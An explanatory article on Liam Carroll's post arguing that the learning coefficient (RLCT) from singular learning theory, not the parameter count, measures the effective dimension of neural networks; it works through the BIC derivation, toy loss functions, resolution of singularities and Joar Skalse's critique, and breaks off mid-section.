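# Liam Carroll on the learning coefficient as the effective dimension of neural networks

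## The post and the parameter count it sets out to replace

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known case. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, built the theory over about twenty years. Its central quantity is a number λ, called the learning coefficient or, in algebraic geometry, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Classical statistics often measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas Watanabe's theory uses λ.

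On 16 June 2023 Liam Carroll explained this idea in "The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks", a post on the forum LessWrong. Carroll claims that a network with a million parameters can be much simpler than one would expect from its parameter count, and that 2λ is the right count of the dimensions that matter.

### Where the post comes from

Carroll finished a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks at the University of Melbourne in October 2021, under the mathematician Daniel Murfet. The post is the first main instalment of a sequence that puts the thesis into "a more palatable format", as Carroll writes on a personal research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*. The Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the work, and Murfet edited it. Carroll published the posts to coincide with a workshop on singular learning theory and AI alignment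 that June.

Carroll has since become a researcher at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit. The institute's staff biography, *Liam Carroll*, lists Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, as a joint funder of his position. That arrangement may have changed, because Murfet and other Timaeus researchers moved to a new alignment organisation, Resolution, in 2026. Carroll was still at the institute in August 2026, as a co-author of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned report on AI agents.

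Carroll acknowledges that little of the mathematics in the post is original. The theorems are Watanabe's, mostly from the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. To make λ intuitive, Carroll treats dimension as the rate at which a certain volume shrinks. This argument follows Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022), who base it on one of Watanabe's theorems in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*. Carroll contributes the exposition, especially a handful of invented loss functions simple enough to check by hand. In the sequence's opening post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Carroll writes that Watanabe has proved the core theorems rigorously, but that their meaning for modern deep learning and for alignment "is still speculative".

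### The Bayesian setting

The data are n examples, each an input x with an output y, drawn independently from a true distribution. Carroll takes the distribution of inputs q(x) as known, and the aim is to learn q(y|x), how outputs depend on inputs. A model is a family of candidates p(y|x,w) for q(y|x), one for each setting w of its d parameters. In the post, every model gives the output as a function f(x,w), such as a neural network, plus Gaussian noise of variance one.

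For a given w, let Lₙ(w) be the average of −log p(y|x,w) over the n examples. It is large when the model assigns low probability to the observed outputs. With Gaussian noise, it equals half the mean squared error plus a constant, so minimizing it is the same as ordinary least-squares fitting.

A Bayesian does not pick one best w. The starting point is a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameter settings chosen before seeing data, and the data then reweight it into a posterior:

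posterior(w) = φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw.

The normalising constant Zₙ, called the evidence, is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior. Its negative logarithm, Fₙ = −log Zₙ, is called the free energy, a term from physics. Restricting the integral to one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. So which kind of solution a Bayesian learner ends up with depends on the size of each region's integral.

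Engineers instead train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the slope of the loss down to a single w. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent. This section covers only the Bayesian learner.

Lₙ(w) varies with the dataset, so Watanabe studies the underlying shape using the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), the average of log [q(y|x) / p(y|x,w)] over inputs and true outputs. As n grows, Lₙ(w) approaches K(w) plus a constant independent of w, so Carroll calls K the loss landscape. K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model with parameters w equals the truth. Under Gaussian noise, K(w) is half the average squared difference between f(x,w) and the true function.

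A parameter w is true if K(w) = 0. Statisticians use the term "realisability" for the assumption that at least one true parameter exists. Carroll concedes that this assumption is unrealistic in practice and treats it as a starting point. Wei and colleagues call it critical to the standard results, which must be modified if it does not hold.

### Regular and singular models

The Fisher information matrix I(w) separates easy models from hard ones. It is a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the derivatives of log p(y|x,w) with respect to parameters j and k. At a true parameter it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, so it describes how the loss curves upward around a perfect solution. If its determinant is zero, the matrix is degenerate and the loss has no curvature in some direction.

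A model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same distribution and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere (the loss curves upward in every direction). Any other model is singular. Carroll calls these models "strictly singular" because Watanabe's theory also covers regular models as a special case.

The standard example of a regular model is a straight-line fit, f(x,w) = w₁x + w₂. Different slopes and intercepts give different lines, so the first condition holds. The sensitivities of f to its two parameters are x and 1, and the Fisher information matrix has rows (E[x²], E[x]) and (E[x], 1), where E is the average over inputs. Its determinant is the variance of x. This is positive as long as the inputs are not all identical, and K is then a bowl with a single lowest point.

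Now replace the line by one unit of a neural network, f(x) = a·max(0, bx). The function max(0, ·), which passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones, is the ReLU, a common ingredient of networks. Doubling b and halving a leaves the output exactly as it was. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet gives this rescaling as the reason one can look at a ReLU network and know at once that it is singular. The matrix confirms it: a times the sensitivity to a always equals b times the sensitivity to b, and such a linear dependence forces the determinant to zero. The true parameters form a curve along which the product ab stays constant. (Murfet also calls this symmetry "boring". If rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, it would be a technicality. Other sources depend on the function that the network has learned.)

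The two ways a model can fail to be regular differ greatly in severity. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, which already breaks the first condition. But a swap produces a separate copy of the solution elsewhere in parameter space. One can analyse each copy on its own and add up the results, and the copies change the free energy by a constant. Carroll therefore treats non-uniqueness as easy to handle and focuses on the degenerate matrix. Besides neural networks, Carroll's list of singular models includes mixture models, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines, all of which have hidden parts that the data do not directly determine.

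### How the parameter count enters, and where the derivation breaks

The parameter count that Carroll wants to replace comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a classical approximation to the free energy that statisticians use to choose between models.

For large n the factor exp(−nLₙ(w)) is tiny except near the setting ŵ with the lowest loss, so only the neighbourhood of ŵ matters to the integral. There, expand the loss to second order. The first-order term vanishes because the slope at a minimum is zero, which leaves

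Lₙ(w) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ),

where I is the Fisher information matrix, the large-n limit of the second derivatives of Lₙ. The prior hardly varies over so small a neighbourhood, so its value at ŵ can stand in for it. The evidence becomes

Zₙ ≈ exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · ∫ exp(−(n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ)) dw.

What remains is the integral of a d-dimensional bell curve. Turn the axes so that they line up with the principal directions of the matrix, and call the curvatures along them μ₁ to μ_d. The integral then splits into d separate ones, and direction j contributes √(2π/(nμⱼ)). Multiplying them together gives

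(2π)^(d/2) · n^(−d/2) / √det I.

Here is the parameter count. Each direction supplies one factor of 1/√n, because the posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n along it, and d directions supply n to the power −d/2. Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression yields

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − log φ(ŵ) − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det I.

The last three terms do not grow with the amount of data. (Carroll's version prints the determinant where its logarithm should stand, a slip with no consequence for that reason.) Without them the result is the BIC:

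BIC = nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Many textbooks give twice this number. The first term measures how badly the best parameters fit the data, and the second is a complexity penalty that depends on the model only through d.

With 10,000 examples, the natural logarithm of n is about 9.2, so each parameter adds about 4.6 to the BIC. An extra parameter therefore lowers the BIC only if it makes the observed data more than 100 times as probable, where 100 is the square root of 10,000. That is a sensible requirement for adding a curve to a straight line. For a network with a million parameters, the penalty is 4.6 million, or about 460 per example. No improvement in fit could plausibly offset that, so anyone choosing models by the BIC would almost never use a deep network.

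Wei and colleagues say that this verdict rests on "a serious mathematical error", which shows up in the derivation above when one of the curvatures μⱼ is zero, as it is for the ReLU unit. The contribution √(2π/(nμⱼ)) then has a zero in the denominator, so the formula gives infinity even though the evidence is finite. The approximation fails because it describes the loss only by its curvature, and the loss has no curvature in that direction.

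The loss is constant along the curve of constant ab, so the posterior never narrows in that direction, however much data arrives. The direction therefore contributes no factor of 1/√n and should carry no penalty, which could be handled in this case by counting one parameter fewer. Curvature can also be zero where the loss does rise, but more slowly than a square, as w⁴ does near zero. The posterior then narrows at a different rate, and neither keeping nor dropping the parameter gives the right penalty. A second-order expansion can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because the second-order term is zero in both. In a regular model, the posterior also approaches a normal distribution around the best setting, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information matrix divided by n. This companion result to the BIC fails here too, because a degenerate matrix has no inverse.

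Carroll's argument overturns less of classical statistics than the contrast between d and λ might suggest. A reader commenting on his opening post called that contrast "a bit of a strawman", correctly pointing out that Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, a central classical account of generalisation, depends on how many distinct behaviours a model can produce and not on how many parameters it has. The same comment grants that the theory's predictions also fail to explain why neural networks generalise. Wei and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that large networks can fit even random labels, so measures of what a network *could* fit are enormous. Carroll's argument is strongest against a narrower target, the BIC and the Gaussian approximation behind it, where d appears explicitly and the derivation is invalid for networks.

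### One complexity for every setting

The BIC's penalty, (d/2) log n, does not depend on w, which matters to Carroll at least as much as the penalty's size. Within one regular model, every parameter setting has the same complexity, d/2, as Carroll explains in a reply under the opening post of the sequence. The penalty can therefore favour a small model over a large one, but not one solution over another within the same model. Only fit separates those solutions, apart from constants that become negligible with more data.

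In a neural network, the number of directions that matter can differ between parameter settings. A ReLU unit with ten inputs has eleven parameters: ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is nonzero, a small change in any direction except the rescaling alters the function, so ten directions matter. If it is zero, the unit is switched off. The incoming weights can then change without affecting the output, and the only direction that still matters is the outgoing weight. The parameter count is eleven in both cases, but the second solution has fewer directions that matter, so it is natural to call it simpler.

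Such a count would already vary from point to point, as Carroll wants, but it would miss any change in the loss that is flatter than quadratic, because it relies on a second-order expansion. Watanabe's λ replaces d/2 in the free energy and does not rely on curvature. Carroll defines it through the volume of parameter settings whose loss is nearly zero.

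## Effective dimension defined by volume and tested on examples

Before introducing λ, Carroll tries a simpler measure of effective dimension, the number of directions in which the loss curves upward at a true parameter. This number is the rank of the Fisher information matrix.

### Where the rank works and where it fails

Example 1.1 in the post is a model with two parameters and the loss K = w₁². The true parameters form the line w₁ = 0, and w₂ has no effect. The matrix has 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is one. This is the correct effective dimension, because deleting w₂ leaves a regular one-parameter model that makes the same predictions. Carroll calls such cases minimally singular, meaning that in suitable coordinates K is a sum of d₁ squares, with d₁ smaller than d. Replacing d with d₁ corrects the BIC, as it did for the ReLU unit.

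In Example 1.2 the loss is K = ½w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the true parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. Every second derivative of K is zero at the origin, so the Hessian has rank zero there. Using this rank as the effective dimension gives zero, which Carroll calls "ridiculous". Zero effective dimensions should mean that no small change in the parameters changes the loss, but the loss rises as soon as both parameters are nonzero.

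Carroll invented these loss functions, and he remarks in a footnote that it is fairly easy to build a model with a given K but leaves that to the reader. For Example 1.2, we can use the very small neural network f(x,w) = w₂·tanh(w₁x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that nearly equals its argument close to zero. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1. Then K is half the average of w₂²·tanh²(w₁x), which is approximately ½w₁²w₂² for small w₁.

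If the truth is instead tanh(x), the same network produces it at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two parameters at that point are x/cosh²(x) and tanh(x). Neither is a constant multiple of the other, so the matrix has full rank (provided the inputs take more than one nonzero absolute value) and K is shaped like a bowl there. Changing the truth has changed the loss from a cross to a bowl, although the architecture still has two parameters. A sensible measure of dimension therefore has to depend on the truth as well as the architecture.

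### Dimension as the rate at which a volume shrinks

Halving the side of a square divides its area by 2², and halving the edge of a cube divides its volume by 2³, so the exponent is the dimension. Carroll applies the same idea to parameters that are almost true, those with K(w) < ε, by considering how fast the prior probability of that region, V(ε), falls as ε goes to zero.

Take the minimally singular case, K = c₁w₁² + … + c_d₁w_d₁², with positive coefficients and the other parameters free. The condition K < ε confines the first d₁ parameters to an ellipsoid and leaves the rest alone. Substituting uᵢ = wᵢ√(cᵢ/ε) turns the ellipsoid into a unit ball, whose volume does not depend on ε, and each of the d₁ substitutions contributes a factor √(ε/cᵢ). Hence

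V(ε) ≈ constant · ε^(d₁/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d₁).

The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε. For any fixed number a between 0 and 1,

λ = lim log[V(aε)/V(ε)] / log a as ε → 0.

With d₁ squared terms, λ is d₁/2, so the effective dimension 2λ is d₁. In a regular model, the effective dimension is d. The curvatures cᵢ affect only the constant factor in the volume.

The evidence also depends on this volume. The factor exp(−nK) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it. Apart from the fit term, the evidence therefore behaves like V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is λ log n, so λ replaces d/2 in the free energy.

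Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to single out the almost-true region within its surroundings each time an already small error is halved. Each parameter of a regular model contributes half a bit to this number. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, whereas curvature can change. For example, measuring a parameter in units ten times larger multiplies the curvature by 100.

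### Half a dimension

Carroll's Example 1.3 has one parameter and K = w⁴, so K < ε when |w| < ε^(1/4). For K = w², the bound is √ε. When ε falls 10,000-fold, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the quadratic interval shrinks by a factor of 100, from ±0.01 to ±0.0001, while the quartic interval shrinks only by a factor of 10, from ±0.1 to ±0.01. The exponent of ε is λ, so λ is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, and the effective dimensions, 2λ, are 1 and ½.

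The quartic model still has one parameter, but its effective dimension is ½ because reaching a given loss requires half as many correct digits of w as in the quadratic case. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a fractional count "may be disconcerting", but argue that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful number of effective parameters.

A wide quadratic valley can look flatter than a quartic one. In the comments under *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll compares w²/10 with w⁴ and replies that the higher power is always flatter near zero. The intervals where each function is below ε have the same width at ε = 0.01, and by ε = 10⁻⁶ the quartic's interval is ten times wider. With w²/1000, the widths match only at ε = 10⁻⁶. Since ε corresponds to 1/n, the quartic's interval would not become the wider one until there were about a million examples.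 λ describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and if the curvature is small enough, no realistic amount of data comes close to that limit.

### The logarithm that the post leaves out

The post never computes the volume for Example 1.2, the case that defeated the rank. Take a uniform prior on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, and write s = √(2ε), so that K < ε exactly when |w₁w₂| < s. By symmetry V(ε) equals the part of the unit square where w₁w₂ < s. For w₁ below s every w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of s. For larger w₁ the other parameter can go only up to s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 gives s·log(1/s). Altogether

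V(ε) = s(1 + log(1/s)), with s = √(2ε).

Since s is proportional to ε^(1/2), λ is ½. This gives an effective dimension of one, which is far more reasonable than zero and matches the plain valley in Example 1.1.

The logarithm arises because the two lines cross. A single valley K = ½w₁² would have V = s. At s = 0.001, the cross has 7.9 times that volume, even though it consists of only two lines, because the low-loss region widens along both lines near the origin.

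Carroll writes the general law as V(ε) = cε^λ plus smaller terms, which has no room for a logarithm. The full law, which Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state for every non-negative analytic function, is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where the whole number m is the multiplicity. It is 1 for a sum of squares and 2 for the cross. Carroll's version is correct when m = 1, an assumption that Wei and colleagues state explicitly in the argument the post follows.

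The omission does not invalidate the definition of λ, because the limit formula still gives ½ for the cross, but it does make convergence slow. At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ the local rate of shrinkage is still only 0.44. The multiplicity also lowers the free energy by (m − 1) log log n, according to a theorem of Watanabe's that Lin (2010) quotes in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. This term is not negligible for the cross with 10,000 examples, where λ log n is 4.6 and log log n is 2.2.

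In *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, Wei and Lau (2023) give the same values, λ = ½ and m = 2, for the tanh network when the truth is zero. When the truth is tanh(x), the loss is a bowl in two parameters, so λ is 1. The ratio between the two values of λ can be larger in other networks. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies a network that computes b·aʳ·xʳ, with parameters a and b, and finds that λ is 1/(2r) when the truth is zero and ½ for any other truth the network can produce inside its parameter range. At r = 5, the effective dimension is 1/5 when the truth is zero and 1 for those other truths.

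All these values hold for unlimited data. Wei and Lau plot the tanh network's posterior for a truth away from the crossing. With 5,000 examples, it is still far from the bell shape that a regular point eventually produces.

### Reading λ off a product

When K is a product of powers, no integration is necessary. Suppose that near a true parameter, which can be taken as the origin,

K = w₁^(2k₁) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d).

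Algebraic geometers call this normal crossing form. Then λ is the smallest value of 1/(2kⱼ) among the parameters with kⱼ ≠ 0, and m is the number of parameters that attain that minimum.

The example K = w₁⁴w₂² shows why the highest power determines the exponent of ε. For a fixed w₂, K < ε when |w₁| < ε^(1/4)/√|w₂|. The integral of 1/√|w₂| over w₂ is finite, so the volume is a constant times ε^(1/4), and w₂ affects only the constant. In Example 1.2 the integrand is 1/|w₂| instead. Its integral diverges, and cutting it off at s produces the logarithm.

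Lin proves that when two losses have no parameters in common, the learning coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, while the learning coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. So w₁² + w₂² has λ = ½ + ½ = 1, while w₁²w₂² has λ = ½. The sum is small only when both parameters are close to zero, but the product can be small when just one of them is.

Example 1.4 shows two true parameters in one model with different coefficients. The post prints the loss as K = (w + 1)²w⁴ and puts the true parameters at −1 and 1, but the printed function vanishes at −1 and 0. A reader pointed out the mismatch in the comments. The next post in the sequence has the loss that fits the text:

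K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴.

Near −1 the second factor is about 16, so K ≈ 16(w + 1)² and λ is ½. Near 1, K ≈ 4(w − 1)⁴ and λ is ¼. These are local coefficients, and the model's global coefficient is the smallest of them, here ¼, because the volumes add and the one that shrinks most slowly dominates the total. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the interval around 1 is about 280 times as long as the one around −1. The misprint does not change either coefficient.

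With two parameters the true set can contain whole lines, and Example 1.5 has three of them:

K = (w₁ + 1)²w₁⁴w₂².

K vanishes on the lines w₁ = −1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Near the origin, K behaves like w₁⁴w₂², so λ is ¼ and m is 1. Near the other crossing, (−1, 0), it behaves like (w₁ + 1)²w₂², so λ is ½ and m is 2. Carroll concludes that the global coefficient is ¼, which is correct, and that the posterior is most concentrated around the origin.

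The second conclusion needs qualifying. At any other point (0, c) on the line w₁ = 0, the loss is approximately c²w₁⁴, which again gives λ = ¼ and m = 1, so the origin shares the lowest coefficient with the rest of the line. The constant does change along the line, because the low-loss strip widens towards the origin in proportion to 1/√|w₂|. If w₂ ranges uniformly from −1 to 1, the tenth of the line nearest the origin holds about 32% of the strip's volume. Most of the volume is still elsewhere, and collecting more data does not change the proportion.

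The product rule also assumes that the true parameter lies inside the parameter space. If it lies on the boundary, the shape of the space can affect the coefficient. For the function xy² near the corner x = y = 0, Lin finds a coefficient of 2/3 on the wedge where x ≤ y and 1/2 on the wedge where y ≤ x.

### Changing coordinates until the loss is a product

Most loss functions are not products of powers. Even the ordinary bowl K = w₁² + w₂² is not, and another reader of the post asked what change of coordinates would put it into the required form. The following one does:

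w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂.

Here u₂ is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (w₁, w₂). Substituting gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so it cannot affect the exponent, which leaves the power u₁².

Reading off ½ at this stage would be wrong, because the new coordinates distort areas. The entire line u₁ = 0 corresponds to the single point w₁ = w₂ = 0, and a strip around that line corresponds to a much smaller region around the point. The Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a change of coordinates stretches area, is |u₁| here. When it contains uⱼ to the power hⱼ, the rule becomes

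λ = the smallest of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ).

With h₁ = 1 and k₁ = 1, this gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Computing the volume directly also gives λ = 1, because the region K < ε is a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε¹. These coordinates cover only the directions with finite slope, but swapping the roles of w₁ and w₂ covers the rest and gives the same value.

Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates, possibly in several overlapping pieces, exists near every zero of an analytic function, meaning a function that a convergent power series describes near each point. Watanabe's insight was to apply this theorem, called resolution of singularities, to K. The theorem also explains why λ is always a ratio of whole numbers, since hⱼ and kⱼ are whole numbers. Networks built from tanh are analytic, but networks that use ReLU may not be, because ReLU has a kink. Carroll says only that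 an extension to non-analytic losses seems likely.

The coordinates are known to exist, but finding them is hard. Lin wrote in 2010 that the available software for resolving singularities could not handle statistical problems of realistic size. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm, but only for polynomials in two parameters.

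Watanabe's own definition of λ starts elsewhere, and Carroll puts it in an appendix. It uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw,

which converges when z is positive and blows up at certain negative values, its poles. The pole nearest zero is at −λ, and its order is m. Neither of the following checks is in the post. For K = w⁴ with a uniform prior on [0, 1], the integral of w^(4z) is 1/(4z + 1). This blows up at z = −¼, so λ = ¼, as in Example 1.3. For the cross on the unit square the integral is 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order two at −½ and so confirms both λ = ½ and m = 2.

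### The upper bound and the factor of two

In every example so far λ is at most d/2. Watanabe proves that this holds in general, and the volume definition shows why. Near a true parameter inside the parameter space, a smooth loss rises by at most a constant multiple of the squared distance from that parameter. The region K < ε therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to √ε, and the volume of that ball is proportional to ε^(d/2). V(ε) is at least as large as the ball's volume, so λ is at most d/2.

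The theorem requires positive prior density at some true parameter. If K = w² and the prior density is proportional to |w|, the prior acts like a Jacobian with h = 1, and λ is 1, twice the theorem's maximum of ½.

A sharper bound, which Graziani takes from Lin's work, is λ ≤ (d + r)/4, where r is the rank of the Fisher matrix. The effective dimension 2λ is therefore at most r + (d − r)/2, so each direction without curvature adds at most half a dimension. Along such a direction the loss can rise no faster than a fourth power, because a cubic term would make it negative on one side. The effective dimension is also at least r, because the r quadratic terms alone make the volume shrink at least as fast as ε^(r/2). For Example 1.2 at the origin, d = 2 and r = 0, so the effective dimension is between 0 and 1. The true value is 1, while the rank test gave 0.

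The factor of two between λ and a dimension appears because loss grows with the square of distance. A region of loss below ε therefore has a width of about √ε, and ε^λ is √ε to the power 2λ. When correcting a formula in reply to a reader, Carroll mistakenly put a 2 in front of the limit that defines λ, which gives the dimension instead. The formula in the post is right. The factor also matters when reading Lin, who often works with the threshold of the functions themselves when the loss is a sum of squared functions. That threshold equals 2λ.

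## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple model that generalises

Watanabe's main theorem puts λ log n where the Bayesian information criterion has (d/2) log n. For a fixed model and a growing dataset, the free energy is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ has the lowest achievable loss and, among the parameters that achieve it, the lowest λ. In the second main post of the sequence Carroll drops the last two terms and calls the rest the WBIC, short for widely applicable Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe uses that name for an estimator of the free energy, the average of nLₙ(w) over a posterior whose likelihood carries the exponent 1/log n. One can compute Watanabe's WBIC without knowing λ or w₀, whereas Carroll's expression requires both.

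The free energy also determines how well a Bayesian predicts new data. The ratio Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ is the probability that a learner who has seen n examples gives to the next output, so the expected loss on that output is the expected rise in free energy. The fit term contributes L(w₀), the expected loss at w₀. The complexity term contributes λ(log(n + 1) − log n), which is about λ/n. Watanabe proves the result that this shortcut suggests:

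expected generalisation loss = L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms.

For a regular model, λ/n becomes d/(2n). The proofs assume independent examples, an analytic K and a prior that is positive at w₀. They also assume either that the model contains the true distribution or that the loss differences near the best parameters satisfy a condition on their variance.

### Two minima with different coefficients

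Carroll's example K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, with λ = ½ at w = −1 and λ = ¼ at w = 1, shows how strong the preference for low λ is. Carroll ignores the random difference between Lₙ and its average and assumes a uniform prior, so the posterior mass near each point is proportional to the integral of exp(−nK) over that region.

The integral is about 0.44/n^(1/2) near −1 and about 1.28/n^(1/4) near 1. The region around 1 therefore holds about 2.9·n^(1/4) times as much mass as the region around −1. That is 9 times as much at n = 100, or 90% of the posterior, and 29 times as much at n = 10,000, or 97%. Reaching 99% takes about 1.4 million examples. A difference of ¼ in λ shifts the posterior slowly as n grows, but the differences can be far bigger in a large network.

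Carroll then raises the loss at 1 to C = 0.1, intending to show that a Bayesian with little data can prefer a simpler solution to a more accurate one. Numerical integration does give the region around 1 more posterior probability than the region around −1 until about n = 17. But the change also raises the second derivative at 1 to about 1.5, so λ there is now ½, the same as at −1. The region around 1 is preferred at small n because it is wider, not because λ is lower there. The second derivative at −1 is about 46, which makes the region around 1 about 5.6 times as wide, and the penalty exp(−0.1n) cancels that factor at n ≈ 17.

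The trade-off does occur when the coefficients differ. If one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's and its λ is 100 lower, the less accurate solution is favoured until about 117,000 examples, after which 0.01n exceeds 100 log n.

All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior. Watanabe's theorems don't establish that gradient descent favours low λ or that a low λ means a simple function, but explaining why trained networks generalise also requires both claims.

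### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

When asked whether gradient descent also moves towards low λ, Carroll said he expects it to behave roughly like sampling from the posterior, but called this "just a postulate for the moment". Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant that adds random noise to each step, does behave like a particle wandering over the loss landscape. For Carroll, the open question was how closely ordinary gradient descent resembles this variant.

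The two-minimum example shows how the postulate can fail. Carroll agrees with a reader that gradient descent gets stuck in whichever basin is closer to its starting point. The ridge between the basins is at w = −⅓, so small steps from a random start between −2 and 2 end at w = 1 about 58% of the time. This figure does not depend on n, whereas the share of the posterior near w = 1 climbs towards 100% as n grows. Carroll suspects that high-dimensional landscapes differ in some relevant way, and calls the matter very much an open problem.

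### Skalse's objection

The best-known criticism of the theory within AI safety grants the postulate about gradient descent and attacks the link between λ and simplicity. It comes from Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation in neural networks before turning to reward learning. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues in four steps:

1. To understand how a learning machine generalises, one must understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it tends to choose.
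2. In a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions determine that bias.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map.
4. The theory therefore cannot explain generalisation.

In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré rejects the third step because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. That is correct, and it is why the tanh network's λ changed when the true distribution changed. But Skalse can restate the step: Watanabe's theorems hold for every analytic map, so they cannot show which functions have a low λ under a particular map. Someone has to work that out for neural networks specifically.

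Skalse's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters. In the version Murfet discusses in the comments, the constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two other parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler solutions, and that the model is therefore biased towards the complicated function.

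The calculation does not support this. If the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors with no parameters in common. Each error contributes ½ to λ, whether or not the true coefficient is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the zero function and x⁴. The two functions differ only in multiplicity, which starts at 1 and increases by k − 1 for each zero coefficient, where k is the number of parameters multiplied to form that coefficient. This gives 11 for the zero function and 7 for x⁴. At equal λ, a higher multiplicity gives a lower free energy, so the tie-break favours the zero function.

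A reader objected that the simple solution had the most freedom, and Skalse agreed that the parameters were "the wrong way around" and changed the post. With the order reversed, x⁴ has multiplicity 11 and the constant function 1 has multiplicity 7. Using multiplicity as a tie-break then supports Skalse's argument, but the learning coefficient λ is still 5/2 for both functions.

A function with a lower learning coefficient is not always simpler. Consider the one-parameter model f = (1 + θ³)x⁴, which satisfies every assumption of the theory. If the true function is x⁴, then the true value of θ is 0 and the loss K is proportional to θ⁶, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero, then the true value of θ is −1 and K is nearly quadratic around it, so λ is ½. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that K = θ⁶ in the first case. To keep K below one in a million, θ must then be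 within 0.1 of its true value if the true function is x⁴, but within about 0.0003 if it is zero. The model therefore learns x⁴ far more easily than the zero function, even though the zero function is simpler.

### What the replies settled

Murfet accepted that such models exist but denied that they contradict the theory. Skalse's idea of simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Murfet's reply describes λ as how hard it is to refine an almost-true parameter inside a given model, so λ is relative to that model. In some models, it can be easier to refine a parameter towards the function x⁴ than towards the zero function.

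Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how any model with more parameters than data can generalise, when criteria like the BIC suggest it should not. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the datasets people care about. Murfet judged the existing results "far from resolving" it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also granted that expository posts had led some readers to believe otherwise.

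Murfet still claims some progress on the question about networks. Another of Watanabe's formulas gives the expected loss of a single parameter drawn from the posterior as roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss varies across the posterior. Explaining why L₀, λ and ν are small for networks on natural data would therefore explain why those networks generalise. Skalse agreed that this reduction is non-trivial but thought studying the map directly would lead to more progress.

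Carroll defended the title of the second main post, which states that neural networks obey Occam's razor, as ambiguous enough. He called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate in practice. Skalse agreed on both points and thought it almost certain that low λ correlates with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagreed about whether anyone had derived that correlation.

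### How far the link holds in networks

A function can be "simple" in the sense that a smaller network can compute it, and a commenter in Skalse's thread sketched a partial derivation of why networks favour such functions. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and the model has four. The spare unit can duplicate another and share its outgoing weight in any proportion, or it can switch off, which leaves its incoming weights free to vary.

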